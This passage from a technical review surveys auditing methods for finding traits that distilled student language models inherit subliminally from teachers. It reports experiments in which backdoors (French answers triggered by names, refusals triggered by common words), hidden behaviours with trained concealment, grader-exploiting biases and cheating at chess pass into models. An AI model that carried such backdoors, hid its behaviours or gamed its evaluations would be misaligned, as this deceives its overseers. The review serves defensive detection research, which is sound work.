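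### Comparison with ADL

To compare the methods, Kassem and colleagues gave GPT-5.2, a language model, the five texts that activated a latent most strongly and two steered answers, one for each direction. GPT-5.2 had to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning without questioning the student. They scored its answers with the five-point criteria from *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* and compared the scores with the best reported for ADL on each kind of model. Delta-Crosscoder scored about as well as ADL on harmful advice and false facts, and both received full marks on the word game. ADL scored higher on the cat-loving student.

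Kassem and colleagues suggest that the preference is diffuse and depends on context, so ADL benefits from an agent that can ask follow-up questions. But ADL's agent identified the love of cats without asking any questions. It also had more prepared evidence to read, so the difference in score may come from the amount of evidence as well as its quality.

Steering with the averaged difference also seems to work better than steering with the crosscoder's latent, since it brought up cats more clearly on a general prompt. One possible reason is that the preference is largely a constant shift, which averaging preserves but a crosscoder may divide among many latents. Another is that ADL tunes the steering strength for each model, while Delta-Crosscoder takes it from a fixed set.

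Both methods were probably applied to the same student. Each paper describes a Qwen2.5 7B model from Cloud and colleagues that acquired a preference for cats from number sequences, and the ADL experimenters knew of only one such model with a reliable preference. But neither paper identifies the exact released version. If the student is the same, differences between students can't explain ADL's higher score, and the two results cover only one case of subliminal learning.

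To compare the results, researchers could measure the cosine similarity between ADL's averaged difference and the difference between each latent's two decoder vectors. If the cat latent's similarity were much higher than the rest, both methods would have identified much the same change. If many unrelated latents each had a slight similarity, the crosscoder would have split up a shift that is easier to interpret as a whole.

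### Models with different architectures

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* introduces Dedicated Feature Crosscoders for models whose residual streams may differ in width. These crosscoders divide the dictionary into latents for model A only, latents for model B only, and shared latents. An A-only latent's decoder vector for model B is fixed at zero, so training to reconstruct model B's activations can't turn it into a shared latent. In contrast, Delta-Crosscoder's reserved latents have decoder vectors for both models.

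On the artificial data, this design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than DSF or an ordinary crosscoder, especially when the dictionary was smaller than the number of concepts. It also generally produced more false positives. According to the paper, this is a good trade for safety audits, where missing a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one.

The experimenters then compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B. Because the two models divide text into tokens differently, they first had to match positions that cover the same text. With the dedicated crosscoder, they found a Qwen feature that controls agreement with the Chinese Communist Party and a Llama feature for American exceptionalism. With an ordinary crosscoder, they found only a less exclusive version of the Qwen feature. As another check on exclusivity, they trained a linear map from one model's activations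 to the other's and tested whether a feature still had the same steering effect after translation. The dedicated crosscoder's exclusive features were more likely to lose their effect.

These features are large differences between models that different companies trained separately. An inherited preference, however, would probably appear among the shared latents of a crosscoder trained on a student and its foreign teacher, along with everything else the two models have in common.

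Comparing the starting model with the student avoids this, but forcing some latents to belong to only one model works poorly when the student has strengthened a concept that the starting model already had. The crosscoder could use a shared latent for the part of the cat concept that both models have, and a student-only latent for the student's increased liking for cats. The student-only latent would help an investigator notice the change, but it would wrongly suggest that the concept was new.

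A dedicated crosscoder might be more useful for translating the teacher's trait into the student's activation space. The experimenters did this with a Llama direction for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). They found the shared latents whose Llama decoder vectors best matched the direction and took a weighted average of the corresponding Qwen vectors. Adding this average to Qwen made it sycophantic in much the same way. Researchers could translate a foreign teacher's cat direction like this and check whether the student has moved along it since the start of training. The movement would suggest inheritance only if a control student moved less.

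Even a close match would not explain how the trait passed between the models. The crosscoder translates directions from one model to the other by their role in text that both models process, whereas number lists seem to carry a trait through accidental connections specific to one model.

The blog post *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports transfer between model families through ordinary language, which may be a better case for this test. A dedicated crosscoder could represent the meaning of such text with its shared latents, but inspecting the training data might also reveal that meaning.

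## Can weight differences reveal a trait nobody is looking for?

An investigator who uses averaged activations or a crosscoder has to choose text to run through the models, and that text may not bring out the trait. Subtracting one model's weights from another's requires no text. But the result is hard to interpret, because even a small LoRA adapter for a 7-billion-parameter model has about 20 million entries, and most of the changes from training may be unrelated to the trait.

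Egan and colleagues train several students of the same teacher on different tasks, then look for a change that all the students share to about the same degree. They call this method STIFLE (Shared Trait Identification From Learned Ensembles).

### Looking for what stays the same

One teacher with an unknown trait writes m datasets for different tasks, such as number lists, code and news summaries. Each dataset trains a fresh copy of the starting model, which gives m weight updates:

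Δⱼ = θⱼ − θ_start, for j = 1, …, m.

A coding dataset and a dialogue dataset exercise different skills, so the updates should differ in how much of each skill they contain. The trait should vary much less if the teacher puts it into everything it writes, as the theorem of Cloud and colleagues suggests. For any direction v of length 1 in weight space, the coefficient cⱼ(v) = Δⱼ · v measures how far update j moved along v. Egan and colleagues define the inconsistency of v as

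ρ(v) = (variance of cⱼ(v) over the datasets) / (mean of cⱼ(v))².

Doubling every coefficient leaves ρ unchanged, so a faint trait can still be more consistent than a large skill.

To find the most consistent direction, they compute the mean update Δ̄ and the scatter matrix, which records how the updates spread around the mean:

S = (1/m) Σⱼ (Δⱼ − Δ̄)(Δⱼ − Δ̄)ᵀ.

The estimate of the trait direction is

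û = S⁻¹Δ̄ / ‖S⁻¹Δ̄‖.

Multiplying by S⁻¹ shrinks the mean update along directions where the datasets disagree and enlarges it where they agree. Suppose there are three datasets and only two directions that matter, one for the trait and one for a capability such as writing correct code:

| | Trait | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Dataset 2 | 1.2 | 5 |
| Dataset 3 | 0.9 | 9 |
| Mean | 1 | 5 |
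| Variance | 0.02 | 10.67 |
| Mean divided by variance | 50 | 0.47 |

The mean update is (1, 5), and capability makes up 96% of its squared length. The two columns are uncorrelated, so applying S⁻¹ divides each mean by its variance. The result is about (50, 0.47), which is almost entirely in the trait direction.

### What the theorem assumes

Egan and colleagues prove that the estimate is close to the true trait direction under three assumptions:

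- The trait is consistent. It has a positive coefficient in every update and an inconsistency of at most ρ_trait. Every shared capability has an inconsistency of at least ρ_cap, which is much larger.
- The tasks don't require the trait. Across datasets, the trait's coefficient doesn't rise and fall with the coefficient of any capability.
- The datasets vary. Whatever an update contains that is peculiar to its own task cancels out in the average and varies independently of the trait and the shared capabilities.

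They also assume that capability makes up at least as much of the mean update as the trait does. If the trait were much larger, the plain average would already point towards it. If u is the true trait direction, the theorem states that

‖û − (û · u)u‖² ≤ (ρ_trait / ρ_cap)² + O(ε),

where ε measures how far the data depart from the assumptions about correlation and cancellation. The left side is the fraction of the estimate's squared length that points away from the trait. In the example, the two inconsistencies are 0.02 and 0.43, so the bound is about 0.002. The actual fraction is smaller still, about 0.0001.

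An investigator can't check most of these assumptions directly, because that would require knowing the trait direction. The proof also assumes that the shared capabilities span at most m − 2 directions, where m is the number of datasets. That limit is one direction for three datasets and seven for nine, and a run that distils a general assistant probably passes on more than seven separate skills.

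Egan and colleagues compute the scatter matrix S from nine updates, which vary in at most eight directions. Each update has about 20 million entries, so S has no inverse, and they use (S + λI)⁻¹Δ̄ instead, where λ is a positive number and I is the identity matrix. The result is close to the plain average when λ is very large, and close to a direction along which all nine updates have exactly the same coefficient when λ is very small. Nearly any nine vectors in so large a space have such a direction, whether or not the teacher had a trait. STIFLE therefore always returns an answer, and consistency alone can't show that the answer is a disposition.

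### Removing and amplifying the trait

The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and rank-8 LoRA. Each teacher had a system prompt about loving one of nine animals and produced data for ten tasks. In six of them, it continued a list of numbers, colours, people's names, chemical elements, musical instruments or minerals. The other four were code, mathematical reasoning, common-sense reasoning and summaries of news stories.

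A judge model removed answers that hinted at the animal. From the lion-loving teacher's lists of names, it most often removed Lionel and Leo, so some of these tasks let the teacher express the trait through the meaning of its answers. Name lists strongly passed on the preference for all nine animals, perhaps partly because they contained a few associations too weak for the judge to catch.

For each task, Egan and colleagues set aside that task's adapter and computed û from the other nine. They then edited the adapter they had set aside:

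θ(s) = θ_start + Δ − s(Δ · û)û.

At s = 0 nothing changes, and at s = 1 the edit removes the update's whole component along û. Holding out the adapter makes this a fair test, because û can't simply contain a copy of the update that it is supposed to correct. The effect depended on the strength s:

| Strength s | Effect on the student |
|---|---|
| Up to about 1 | The preference disappears and task performance holds up |
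| About 1 to 5 | The preference returns and task performance drops sharply |
| About 5 to 8 | The animal appears even in answers to unrelated questions |
| Above about 8 | The output is incoherent |

For every task, some strength between 0 and 1 removed the preference without harming task performance. This is good evidence that the direction carries the trait, although some of the performance measures were weak. The list tasks measured only whether the student's lists passed the format filter used on the training data, and the code task had no performance measure.

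Amplification matters more when nobody has named the trait. At strengths of about 5 to 8, the student brought up its teacher's animal in answer to questions such as "What is the capital of France?" An investigator could notice this without thinking to ask about animals. Egan and colleagues did not test that step blind, because they counted mentions of an animal they already knew. Minder and colleagues, by contrast, had an agent name the trait without being told it. Egan and colleagues also trained control students but don't report running STIFLE on them. That comparison would show whether amplifying a direction that carries no trait also produces a recurring topic.

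The preference returns when s exceeds 1, which is odd because the edit then reverses the component that training added. At s = 2, the coefficient along û is minus its original value. The structure of LoRA may explain this. Egan and colleagues seem to have edited the factors A and B, because the figure of 20 million matches the number of entries in these adapters' factors, while their products would have about 6.5 billion. Since (−B)(−A) = BA, reversing both factors leaves the weight change as it was. A trait stored in both would therefore vanish at s = 1 and return at full strength at s = 2. If this is what happened, the theorem describes the experiment only loosely, because it treats the updates as vectors that are added, not as factors that are multiplied.

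Amplification also seems to reveal the topic of a trait better than the attitude. The amplified students named their animal both when asked for their favourite animal and when asked for their least favourite. This may partly reflect what students inherit from their teachers. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* reports that students of cat-hating teachers named the cat as an animal they love in 39% of answers, compared with 42% for students of cat-loving teachers and 8% for the original model.

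### What an investigator needs

STIFLE needs several datasets from one teacher and a separate training run for each. A developer who is distilling a model can do this by, for example, splitting the training data by task and training a small adapter on each part. Someone with only the finished student has a single update, so S is zero and the estimate is the update itself.

*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* introduces a method for finding such traits, called the weight lens. It projects the weight changes from a single student's LoRA update onto the model's vocabulary, as Logit Lens does with an activation. The highest-scoring words are candidates for the trait. The method requires neither the training data nor a list of suspected traits, and the paper reports that it identified nearly every student's trait, including colours and art styles.

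The weight lens is thus easier to use than STIFLE, but it depends on the trait having a single-word name. STIFLE returns a direction that an investigator can apply to the model, so in principle it could reveal a disposition such as flattery through the model's behaviour. The experiments don't test this, because every trait was a prompted preference for an animal.

### Are the failures harmless?

Egan and colleagues acknowledge that STIFLE will miss a trait that some datasets pass on much more strongly than others. They call this failure largely benign because they think a trait that transfers so erratically won't show up in enough situations to make the student dangerous.

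This argument conflates consistency across training datasets with consistency across situations. A student could learn a trait equally from every dataset and still show it only in some situations. Something like this happened in the paper's own experiments. Students trained on the two reasoning tasks rarely named their teacher's animal when asked in the usual way, but did so more often when the question also asked for written reasoning, as in their training data. Nief and colleagues had already found that a trait can disappear when the context differs between training and testing. STIFLE still removed the preference from these students, so it may be able to remove traits that depend on context.

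A trait can also be uneven across datasets and still reach the student. Suppose the trait's coefficients in the earlier example were 0, 3 and 0 instead of 0.9, 1.2 and 0.9. The mean is still 1, so a student trained on all three datasets together would acquire about as much of the trait as before, if the updates roughly add up. But the variance rises from 0.02 to 2, and dividing the mean by the variance gives (0.5, 0.47). Only about half of the estimate's squared length is in the trait's direction, and the rest is in the capability's.

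The most worrying traits may be narrow by design, such as a tendency to sabotage code only for one customer. A simpler version is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. *Beyond Owls* shows that a student can inherit one from numbers alone. The experimenters trained a teacher to answer in French when a prompt contained a female name and in English otherwise. Students trained on its number lists answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and never on prompts with male names or no name. The rate was 20.2% for female names the teacher had not seen in training.

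Testing with ordinary questions would not have revealed this behaviour. STIFLE might still return its direction if every dataset passed it on. But an investigator who amplified that direction and asked about the capital of France would notice something only if the amplification produced the behaviour without its trigger. Egan and colleagues leave backdoors to future work.

Conditional traits seem harder to pass on than general ones, which partly supports their view. The students in the French experiment learned to match the probabilities the teacher assigned to each possible next token, which contain much more information than the numbers it wrote. When the experimenters trained a student only on written numbers, they needed 4.5 million lists. That student first answered in French after about 3.4 million examples, and its rate of French answers peaked at 17.0% before falling to 8.5%. By comparison,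 10,000 lists are enough to pass on many animal preferences.

Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, found an even larger difference between methods of distillation. They trained Qwen and Gemma teachers to refuse any request that contained a trigger made of common words, such as "name", "difference" and "many". The table shows the average rate at which four students refused such requests. Before distillation, the rate was 0.75%.

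| Students learned from | Number lists | Answers to ordinary instructions |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher's written output | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| The teacher's probabilities | 5.0% | 57.5% |

Mansurov and colleagues suggest that a backdoor barely changes the teacher's output when the trigger is absent, so the student can learn little about the backdoor from written output. If developers distil only from written text, STIFLE's failures may often be harmless, as Egan and colleagues claim.

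But the claim looks much weaker when developers own the teacher and can also use its probabilities. The refusal backdoor passed strongly through ordinary instructions and barely through numbers, which is the uneven pattern that STIFLE is expected to miss. These data were somewhat related to the trait, because the trigger words were chosen for their frequency in the training text. Even so, a student could inherit a harmful behaviour from one part of a mixed dataset while the other parts made the behaviour's direction look inconsistent.

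The assumption that the tasks don't require the trait could also fail. Egan and colleagues consider this unlikely for a preference or a persona, but it is less clear for a tendency to cheat on tests, which *Beyond Owls* also passed on through numbers. In that experiment, a steering vector pushed the teacher to cheat at computer chess. Students trained on the teacher's number lists tried to hack the game in 58.3% of episodes, compared with 10.9% for the starting model. If such a teacher also cheated on its coding tasks, its cheating and its apparent skill would rise together across datasets, and applying S⁻¹ would mix them.

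### Keeping only the largest change

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, which Naphade, Ramanathan, Ryd and Shenoy presented at an ICML workshop in 2026, introduces two methods that need only one fine-tuned model. One of them, SVD rank truncation, works on the weights. Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes a weight difference as a sum of simple parts, in order of size:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

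Each part maps one input direction vᵢ to one output direction uᵢ, with a strength given by the singular value σᵢ. The method keeps only the first part of every weight difference and adds it to the starting model. If the singular values are 3, 1 and 0.5, for example, the first part has 3² / (3² + 1² + 0.5²) ≈ 88% of the total squared size.

The blog post *SVD on weight differences for model auditing* examined models that had learned an unusual behaviour and then learned not to admit to it. Most of their weight differences had one dominant part. The method is motivated by a hypothesis, which the post describes as speculative and unverified, that this part contains the behaviour and the smaller parts contain the concealment. If so, truncating the smaller parts should produce a model that admits to the behaviour.

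The investigators asked each truncated model 15 general questions, such as what quirk it would normally avoid mentioning. GPT-5 read the answers and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the audit succeeded if at least one was right. The success rate was 85–98% for models trained on documents that described the behaviour, but 18–38% for models trained on conversations that demonstrated it. The method also did worse on behaviours that appear only in particular contexts, such as data poisoning.

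These models came from *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a public collection. The best tool in *AuditBench* had another model write many varied openings for the audited model to continue. It reached 83–87% on the document-trained models without using any weights. *AuditBench* used a weaker investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, so some of the advantage of truncation may come from GPT-5.

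The first part is the largest, but it isn't necessarily the interesting one. The post also describes a test of the method on a model trained to exploit 52 known biases of an automated grader. Keeping one part of each weight difference revealed none of the biases, and keeping two or three parts revealed three of them.

### Amplifying the difference in outputs

The other method, adversarial decoding, doesn't look at the weights. It compares the scores that the fine-tuned model and a reference model give to each possible next token, and exaggerates the difference. Goodfire's *Model diff amplification* gives a formula for the same idea:

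amplified score = score_after + γ(score_after − score_before),

where "before" and "after" refer to the fine-tuning and γ sets the amount of exaggeration.

Suppose the next word will be either a neutral word or a revealing one. The starting model scores them 5 and 0, and the fine-tuned model scores them 5 and 2, so the fine-tuned model writes the revealing word only about 5% of the time. With γ = 2, the revealing word's score rises to 2 + 2 × 2 = 6 while the neutral word's stays at 5, and the revealing word's probability rises to 73%. This can make a tendency obvious even when it is too weak to appear in normal conversation.

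According to *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, adversarial decoding performs about as well as truncation. It also works without the starting model if the investigators use a reference with a safety prompt instead.

### Hidden behaviours that nobody inherited

The collection contains 56 models covering 14 behaviours, including flattery, deferring to users, encouraging emotional attachment, inventing citations, opposing AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. This is a much wider range than favourite animals, and several of the behaviours would matter for safety.

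All of the models learned their behaviour from data that described or demonstrated it. Half of them learned from 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which the model had shown the behaviour. The other half learned from 6,000 conversations, 3,000 of which openly demonstrated it. A version of Claude Sonnet, prompted to act out the behaviour, wrote the demonstrations. Training on them is distillation from a prompted teacher, but an attentive reader of the data could have named the trait. The teacher also came from a different model family than the Llama and Qwen students, so subliminal learning in the strict sense was unlikely.

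Truncation did poorly on the models trained on conversations. These resemble a student trained on number lists more closely than the document-trained models do, because neither has read a description of its own behaviour. Removing concealment can't make a model report something it was never able to describe. According to the post, before any training in concealment, the conversation-trained models confessed only 10.5% of the time, compared with 59% for the document-trained models.

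Another reason to doubt that truncation would work on an inherited trait is that Sheshadri and colleagues trained the behaviour and the concealment as separate adapters and then added them together, which may have made the two easier to separate. A student trained on number lists has no concealment to remove. Its largest change is probably the habit of writing numbers, so keeping only the first part of each weight difference could preserve the format and discard the trait. Adversarial decoding would also exaggerate the number format, unless the reference was a control student that had learned the same format.

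However, a single part can hold an inherited trait. The student that learned the French backdoor from 4.5 million written lists used LoRA of rank 1, so each of its weight differences had only one part. It is unknown whether the trait also ends up in the largest part when a student is trained at a higher rank. Researchers could find out by truncating the weight differences of an existing cat-loving student and its control, then measuring how much of the preference and the number format remains in each.

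## Do comparisons of outputs or checks of the data work as well?

Averaged activations, crosscoders and weight differences require access to the student's internals. An investigator could instead question the student, compare its outputs with another model's, or examine the training data. Some of these approaches reveal an inherited preference at least as clearly as looking inside the model.

### Asking the student

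Direct questioning takes the least effort of these checks, and it works well once the investigator knows which subject to ask about. Blank and colleagues' cat-loving Qwen students named the cat in about two thirds of their answers, so asking one of them about its favourite animal ten times would usually reveal the preference. The investigator also has to ask the starting model the same question, as a baseline.

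Talking with the same student about tax law would probably reveal nothing. Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026), in *Distill to Detect*, describe this as an asymmetry. Someone who plants a preference knows its subject and can check that the model behaves normally elsewhere, while the investigator has to search every subject. If 1,000 subjects were equally likely, an investigator who asked about 50 would have a 5% chance of including the right one.

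Talaei and colleagues tested how well automated auditors handle this. They trained Llama-3.2-3B students to match the output probabilities of a prompted teacher on unrelated text, which passed on a preference for owls or for Fanta, a soft drink. They audited the students at a stage of training when the preference appeared in answers on its own subject but not elsewhere. Petri, an agent that questions a model over many turns, identified the owl preference in 37% of 30 sessions and the Fanta preference in 33%. The investigator agent from *AuditBench* identified them in 13% and 17%.

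Petri normally looks for harmful behaviour, so Talaei and colleagues gave it instructions about preferences, without which it would probably have done worse. Running more sessions and accepting any positive finding doesn't solve the problem, because the investigator can't tell which of the reported preferences is real. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, agents that could only question the models also did much worse than agents that had activation differences.

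To make questioning more effective, Talaei and colleagues train a third model. They start with a frozen copy of the starting model and attach a cartridge, a short block of trainable vectors that acts like an invisible prompt. They then train the cartridge on 5,000 ordinary instructions until the copy's output probabilities approach the suspect's. The cartridge is far too small to copy every change, so they think it keeps the change that recurs across prompts and drops the rest, including whatever was hiding the preference. With the cartridge attached, Petri identified the owl preference in 70% of sessions and the Fanta preference in all of them. The other agent identified them in 30% and 67% of sessions.

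Small size can't be the whole explanation. When Talaei and colleagues instead used LoRA adapters of ranks from 1 to 256, Petri identified the Fanta preference in at most 47% of sessions at any rank. Yet at rank 64 the adapted model named Fanta in 74% of its answers to questions on the subject. An auditor can miss even a strong preference if it never raises the subject. Talaei and colleagues attribute the cartridge's advantage partly to its similarity to the system prompt that gave the teacher its preference. If they are right, the cartridge may work less well when the teacher acquired its trait through fine-tuning.

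### Reading what the student writes

Investigators can also let the student write about anything and then look for passages that another model would find surprising. Researchers introduced this method, called perplexity differencing, in 2026. They took about 10,000 three-token openings from general collections of web text and code. The student continued each opening for up to 100 tokens, always choosing the most probable next token. The researchers then computed each continuation's perplexity under the student and under a reference model:

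PPL(y) = exp(−(1/n) Σₜ log P(yₜ | all earlier tokens)),

where n is the number of tokens in the continuation y. A model that gives every token a probability of 1/2 has a perplexity of 2, and one that gives every token a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20. The researchers ranked the continuations by how much lower the perplexity was under the student, and read the top 10 or 100. A sentence with perplexities of 2 and 20 would therefore rank far above a bland one with 3 and 3.5.

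They tried this on 76 model organisms with between half a billion and 70 billion parameters, including models with backdoors, false beliefs and broad misalignment. For the vast majority, the top continuations revealed the trained behaviour, in some cases even when it was supposed to appear only after a trigger. On the *AuditBench* models, an agent that could read the top continuations identified the hidden behaviour 73% of the time on average, more often than with any other tool compared. The result mostly held when an unrelated model, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, replaced the starting model as the reference, so the method is useful even when the starting model hasn't been released.

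The tests included one subliminal student, a Qwen model with a preference for cats, and its result was ambiguous. Its continuations mentioned cats about as rarely as one would expect without the preference. With one choice of openings and format, however, the top continuation described Qwen as a model designed to write text reflecting the personality and interests of cats. This is a striking clue, but an investigator who did not already suspect a preference for cats could easily dismiss a single odd sentence.

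Choosing the most probable token at every step may explain the weak result. If training raises the probability of "cat" from one in a million to one in ten thousand, "cat" is still never chosen, so the text stays the same.

### Comparing the scores of every token

Small shifts of this kind are still visible in a model's logits, the scores it gives all possible next tokens before converting them to probabilities. Amplifying logit differences, a method Aranguri and McGrath published with Goodfire in 2025, exaggerates these shifts while the student generates text, much as adversarial decoding does. This makes revealing passages more common, whereas perplexity differencing can only rank those the student happens to generate.

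Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) point out in *Diff Mining* that a revealing word with a very low score needs strong amplification, which can make the text incoherent. Suppose a neutral word scores 10 in both models, while "cat" scores 0 in the starting model and 1 in the student. The amplified score of "cat" is 1 + γ, so γ must exceed 9 before "cat" outscores the neutral word. But if training also raised a stray bracket from 3 to 4.5, the bracket's amplified score at γ = 9 is 4.5 + 9 × 1.5 = 18, and the amplified student writes brackets instead.

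Kocher and colleagues avoid this by not generating any text. Their method, Diff Mining, runs both models on ordinary web text and computes the change in every token's logit at every position. It lists the K tokens whose logits rose most at each position, then ranks tokens by how often they appear on these lists. They recommend using 1,000 texts, the first 30 positions of each, and K = 100. In the example, "cat" could appear on these lists even though the student would almost never write it.

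For Cloud and colleagues' cat-loving student model, the token " cats" ranked first, appearing on the list at 11.7% of positions. Thirteen of the top 20 tokens were about cats, pets or animals, including "kitten", "kitty" and "furry", and most of the others were fragments of code. An investigator would easily notice the subject from this list, whereas "cat" ranked only fifth in the list from ADL's Patchscope.

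This evidence is still one list from one student. Kocher and colleagues tested whether an agent could interpret Diff Mining's tokens on models trained on false facts about baking, and the agent did better with those tokens than with tokens from ADL's Logit Lens. They show no list for a control student trained on neutral numbers. The second token on the cat-loving student's list, a fragment of code, appeared at 11.4% of positions, so training on numbers may raise many tokens for reasons unrelated to the trait.

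Diff Mining also performed well on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters that had learned 52 false beliefs about what AI graders reward and had then been trained to hide them. The top tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs. In a similar test, truncating weight differences revealed at most three of them. However, Kocher and colleagues matched the tokens to a list of beliefs they already had. Without that list, an investigator would get a useful lead from "chocolate", which relates to a belief that graders like recipes with chocolate, but would learn very little from "math". The results also depended on the reference text. Colour words were among the top tokens only on multilingual text, where they matched a belief about answers in Spanish.

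### Recovering the teacher's prompt from the data

A developer who still has the training data can examine it before training a student at all. Reading number lists reveals nothing, but *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (September 2026) presents a way to find the prompt that best explains them. The method, called SALVE, relies on a simple fact about prompted teachers. Let s* be the teacher's system prompt and let L(s) be the starting model's average prediction loss on the teacher's answers when its own system prompt is s. Over enough data,

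L(s) − L(s*) = average over requests x of KL(P(· | x, s*) ‖ P(· | x, s)) ≥ 0,

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. No other prompt predicts the data better than the teacher's own, so the prompt with the lowest loss should reveal the trait.

Nobody can try every possible prompt, so SALVE searches in stages. It first freezes the model's weights and trains 128 vectors, which replace the system prompt, to make the numbers as predictable as possible. The experimenters then ask the model to repeat its system prompt, which makes it put the vectors into words. Because the answer is often generic or confused, SALVE builds it sentence by sentence. In each of 12 rounds, it extends four partial prompts in 16 ways each, measures the prediction loss of the 64 candidates on 256 training examples, and keeps the four with the lowest loss. The selection uses only this loss, so nobody needs to suspect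 a trait beforehand.

The main test used number lists from Qwen2.5-7B teachers that loved cats, dogs, eagles or owls, with five runs for each animal. Eighteen of the 20 recovered prompts named the right animal. One described an assistant "with a profound love for cats". The recovered prompts also had nearly the same effect on the model as the originals:

| System prompt | Prediction loss on the lists | Answers naming the animal |
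|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 0.516 | 5% |
| Recovered by SALVE | 0.437 | 88% |
| The teacher's own | 0.410 | 98% |

An earlier method that also translates trained vectors into words identified the animal in 7 of 20 runs. Seven other prompt-search methods never did. Several found gibberish prompts that predicted the numbers much better than the default prompt, so a low loss doesn't guarantee a readable trait.

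SALVE also reliably identified the animal in data from Llama teachers, although ordinary LoRA training on these data hardly changed the students' preferences. The students did pick up the preferences when the experimenters added 16 meaningless tokens to their system prompt or trained only the embedding matrix, which converts tokens into vectors. Whether a student picks up a trait from a dataset can therefore depend on how it is trained. A developer can use SALVE to detect a trait in the data, but not to show that a particular student has it.

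When the experimenters replaced part of the data with neutral number lists, SALVE began to name the animal at about the same mix of data at which the student's preference for it began to rise. SALVE was much less reliable with steered teachers. In about a third of those runs, the search's candidates included a prompt that named the animal, but it selected a different prompt. A steering vector may have no close equivalent in words, so a generic prompt can fit the data better than one that names the animal.

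The experimenters also tried SALVE on more worrying traits, using data that no teacher had written. A small OLMo model scored 740,000 existing pairs of preferred and rejected answers by how well each pair agreed with a prompt describing either flattery or a wish to harm people. Training on the 25,000 highest-scoring pairs made five different models more sycophantic or misaligned. Another model then read each prompt SALVE recovered and made five guesses about the resulting behaviour.

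For almost every student model, at least one of three runs produced a prompt that often led to correct guesses. As a control, prompts were also recovered from randomly chosen pairs, and these almost always scored near zero. This is better evidence about harmful traits than the animal experiments. But these pairs also influenced unrelated models, which suggests that some of the signal was in their meaning, unlike with number lists.

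### Gradients and averages

Hadley and Gultepe looked for the trait in how the starting model responds to the data. They gave it 512 number lists from a steered teacher and 512 from an unbiased one, and compared its average activations. The difference had no detectable relation to the animal. They then computed the average gradient of the prediction loss,

g = average over answer tokens of ∂L/∂h,

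where h is the residual-stream vector at one layer. The gradient describes how the activations would have to change to make the numbers more or less predictable. In Gemma, each dataset's gradient aligned most clearly with the steering vector of its own animal, and steering with the gradient moderately changed the model's preferences. The alignment was weaker in Llama, where steering had no coherent effect.

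The difference between the two measurements makes sense because activations mainly reflect the numbers' meaning, which has little to do with cats, whereas the gradient reflects the change that would have made the model write those numbers. For a steered teacher, that change is the steering vector.

Neither measurement revealed anything in data from prompted teachers. The data may still have contained the information, since SALVE recovered the animal from prompted data in Llama 3.1 8B, a model Hadley and Gultepe also used. One averaged gradient describes a single small step at one layer, while SALVE takes many steps and changes vectors available to every layer, so it is much better suited to finding a prompt.

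Even for steered teachers, Hadley and Gultepe needed the right vectors in advance. The gradient was too weak to promote any animal words directly, and they acknowledge that they probably would not have identified the trait without candidates to compare the gradient with.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, do use activations to predict what a dataset will do. They average the starting model's activations at the last token of each training example, add a multiple α of this average at every layer while the model answers questions, and count how often it gives the suspected answer. On a Qwen3-14B model, the method predicted these rates:

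| Suspected preference | Before training | After training | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |

The first two predictions are close, but the method greatly underestimated the preference for Reagan. It also predicted that the rate for New York City would rise, but the rate collapsed. Training on neutral data also made the model stop naming New York City, so something other than the suspected preference probably caused that collapse. Wang and colleagues tried values of α from 0 to 8 and reported the best result. A developer who doesn't yet know the outcome may find it harder to choose α.

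Wang and colleagues' positive results don't necessarily contradict the failure of activations in Hadley and Gultepe's audit. They modelled their datasets partly on earlier work that passed on preferences through ordinary language, and their filters may have left weak associations in the text. Averaging just four examples raised the predicted rate for Reagan from 9.4% to 15.6%, which would be surprising if each example carried only a faint accidental signal. The investigator also has to suspect a trait before using the method, because learning anything about Reagan requires asking about favourite leaders.

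### What each method requires

The table compares these methods with ADL. "Scores" means the probabilities or logits that a model gives to possible tokens.

| Method | Student | Starting model | Training data | Candidate traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct questioning | Answers | Answers, as a baseline | No | Yes |
| Perplexity differencing | Answers and scores | Scores, or those of an unrelated model | No | No |
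| Logit-difference amplification | Scores | Scores | No | No |
| Diff Mining | Scores | Scores | No | No |
| Cartridge distillation | Scores | Weights | No | Only the kind of trait, in the tests |
| ADL | Weights | Weights | No | No |
| SALVE | Not needed | Weights | Yes | No |
| Gradient audit | Not needed | Weights | Yes | Yes |
| Prediction from data averages | Not needed | Weights | Yes | Yes |

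Someone who can get scores for the whole vocabulary usually also has the weights, so Diff Mining's lighter requirements matter less in practice than they appear to in the table. Its main advantage over ADL is simplicity, since it doesn't require choosing a layer or searching over scaling factors. It is also at least as good as ADL at naming the subject for the cat-loving student.

Access to a model's internals is more useful for testing a suspicion. Removing a direction from a student's activations, as Blank and colleagues did, can show that the direction causes the preference, which a list of tokens can't show. Internals might also help with dispositions that favour no particular words, but nobody has shown this for a trait inherited from number lists.

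A developer who distils a model from a prompted teacher can run SALVE on the data first and Diff Mining on the finished student. Someone who has only the downloaded student can't use SALVE. If the student's starting model is also unavailable, they can still use perplexity differencing with an unrelated reference model, although this gave only one ambiguous clue about the cat-loving student.

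## How sure can one be that a difference is an inherited disposition?

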